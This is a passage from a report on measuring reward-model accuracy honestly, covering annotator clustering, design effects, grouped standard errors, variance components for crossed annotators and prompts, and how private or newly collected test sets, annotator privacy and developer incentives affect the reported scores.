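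Choosing which data to train on is also tuning, and so is deciding when to stop. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models were most accurate on held-out data after one pass through the training set. They trained for three passes to study memorization, and accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. If a developer used the final test to choose the number of passes, that test would no longer be a fully independent check on the model.

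A developer can also decide in advance how to interpret the result. Before training two small networks to compare them, Kirin fixed the data, the range of settings and the rule for declaring a winner, and stored a digital fingerprint of the plan. The pair network scored 0.7 points higher, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which counted as unresolved under the rule. Without the rule, it would have been easy to present the result as a small win.

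### How few annotators make a score uncertain

A group-disjoint test is less precise than its size suggests. If a reward model predicts one annotator well and another badly, then 200 comparisons from each mostly provide repeated measurements of two people. The design effect expresses the loss as the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of comparisons per annotator and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in whether the model is right that lies between annotators. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

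Suppose the 50,000 comparisons in the example came from 50 annotators. Ten of them are new, and each has 200 comparisons on new prompts. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 2,000 comparisons then give about as much information as 183 independent ones, and the 95% interval around an accuracy of 65% widens from about ±2 points to ±7. The table shows how much the number of annotators matters when the total stays at 2,000 comparisons.

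| Annotators | Comparisons each | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | ±2.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.45 | 1,379 | ±2.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 2.95 | 678 | ±3.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 10.95 | 183 | ±6.9 |

More labels from the same ten people would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of annotators divided by ρ, here 10/0.05 = 200. The 8,000 comparisons by the new annotators on known prompts are worth 195 independent ones, 12 more than the 2,000 comparisons are worth.

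Even ±7 points is too narrow. Anglin recommends also correcting for the number of annotators by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a value from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of annotators minus one. For ten annotators the multiplier is 2.26, which widens the interval to ±8 points. A test of this size could not detect a gap as small as the 2.8 points between known and new labelers for InstructGPT. Rotating through all 50 annotators would narrow the interval to about ±3 points.

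The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption, but not an extreme one. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used the same value to plan a check of a judge model against human raters. With 48 items per medical question, this gave a design effect of 3.35. A developer with annotator identifiers can calculate ρ instead of assuming it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to get the standard error directly from the scores:

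SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of test items, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items from the same group. If the model tends to be right or wrong on a whole group together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, they roughly cancel.

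Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests to account for groups of related questions. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, but on the reading test RACE-H it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. For preference data, that would mean reporting, for example, "2,000 comparisons from 10 annotators".

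Grouping sometimes makes little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) grouped Arena votes by prompt and found that the errors grew by less than 0.1% in nearly every comparison between models, because prompts rarely recur within a comparison. That result doesn't cover grouping by voter, which would matter if a few people cast many of the votes.

The formula also becomes unreliable when there are few groups. Anglin compared several methods on simulated data in which each person wrote about 30 texts. With 20 people, a bootstrap that resampled whole people gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only 91.7% of the time. Resampling people and then texts within each person raised this to 94.7%. An analytic interval that used the effective sample size and the t correction also reached 94.7%. Both bootstraps included a small adjustment for scores near 0 or 100%. With about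 three texts per person, resampling only people was accurate enough.

When annotators and prompts cross, both add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates a separate variance for each crossed factor, such as items, wordings of the prompt and judges, and then projects how precise a planned test would be. A simple version for preference data is

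variance of the score = σₐ²/A + σₚ²/P + σₑ²/n,

where A, P and n are the numbers of annotators, prompts and comparisons, and the σ² terms are the variances due to annotators, to prompts and to everything else. Suppose annotators account for 5% of the variation and prompts for 10%, and ten annotators make 2,000 comparisons on 400 prompts. The interval is ±7.0 points. Spreading the comparisons over 800 prompts leaves it at ±7.0, while doubling the annotators cuts it to ±5.3. In the paper's own applications, the choice of judge was most often a main source of variance, and repeating the same query mattered much less.

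Comparisons between two models are more precise if both are tested on the same items. Miller advises calculating the difference on each item and computing the standard error from those differences, again by group. If two reward models each have a standard error of 3.5 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the correlation is 0.9, it falls to 1.6. The same calculation works for an inflation gap that the developer measures with two models on the same comparisons.

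Sencar and colleagues used a simpler method. They had three scholars judge each of 150 test questions, took the majority verdict on each, and tested significance across the 150 questions instead of the 450 judgements. This accounts for repeated judgements of the same question, but it treats the three scholars as fixed, so the result could differ with three other scholars.

### Private and newly collected tests

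Keeping a test private stops developers from training on it, but its annotators may still be people who labeled the training data. If one contractor supplies workers for both, the test measures how well the model predicts those workers' judgments.

A new collection can remove several shared sources at once if it starts after training has ended and uses different people who write their own prompts. The test by Sencar and colleagues did not use new people. Its three judges were team leaders who had also supervised the training data. The researchers checked whether each leader treated questions from their own team differently. One favoured the newly trained models more on those questions, while the other two favoured them more on other teams' questions. This is some reassurance against simple favouritism.

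For a fixed number of labels, it is better to recruit many people and ask each for a few. Recruiting and briefing them costs more than having ten people each provide more labels, but the test covers a far wider range of tastes.

Private tests also become less reliable if developers submit many versions of a model and keep the best, as some did on Arena. The organiser can limit this by capping submissions and publishing how many each developer made.

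### What stands in the way

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold annotator identifiers. Even without a name, a code that links hundreds of one person's conversations may let a reader work out who that person is, for example if one conversation mentions a town and another a rare illness.

The developer could assign each annotator at random to one of ten groups and publish the group number with each record instead of an individual code. Outsiders could then hold out whole groups without being able to link one person's records. This proposal would hide the busiest workers poorly in HH-RLHF, where about 20 people supplied most of the data, because each group would contain only about two of them. Outsiders also couldn't calculate ρ for individual annotators, so the developer would have to publish it.

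Leakage from pretraining is harder to rule out. Sencar and colleagues point out that many developers build on released models whose original training data are unavailable. If a public preference dataset was in that training data, a new split can't keep the test annotators' responses out of training. The group-disjoint score would then be too high and the inflation gap too small. Scoring the starting model on both test sets, as the PRISM studies did, shows whether one is easier for it, but not whether both were in its pretraining data. Data collected after the model's pretraining ended give a stronger test.

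Developers also have a commercial reason to keep reporting only random-split scores. Group-disjoint scores will often be lower, so the first company to publish only those would look worse than its rivals. If it publishes both, readers can still compare companies on the random split.

The table summarises which steps are established and who can take them.

| Step | Status | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
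| State the intended use | Standard in medical reporting | Developers for their own claims, outsiders for their own tests |
| Keep each person's records together | Established in medicine and common for personalised reward models | Anyone with identifiers |
| Report four scores for crossed annotators and prompts | Recommended in biology since 2012, a proposal for preference data | Outsiders with Community Alignment, otherwise the developer |
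| Report random and group-disjoint scores at equal training size | Done in some research, a proposal as a routine | Anyone who can train a reward model on data with identifiers |
| Calculate errors by group | Established statistics | Anyone with item-level results and group labels |
| Collect a test from new people | Established | Outsiders with a budget |
| Keep the same people out of every training stage | Proposal | The developer |
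| Publish group numbers instead of annotator codes | Proposal | The developer |

Lack of software is unlikely to prevent proper reporting. *evalci* (2026), a free Python package, uses decades-old methods to calculate paired comparisons and standard errors for grouped items from tables of item-level results. Outsiders can retrain small reward models on public data, but they can't find out whether a commercial chatbot's annotators also labelled its test data unless the developer tells them.
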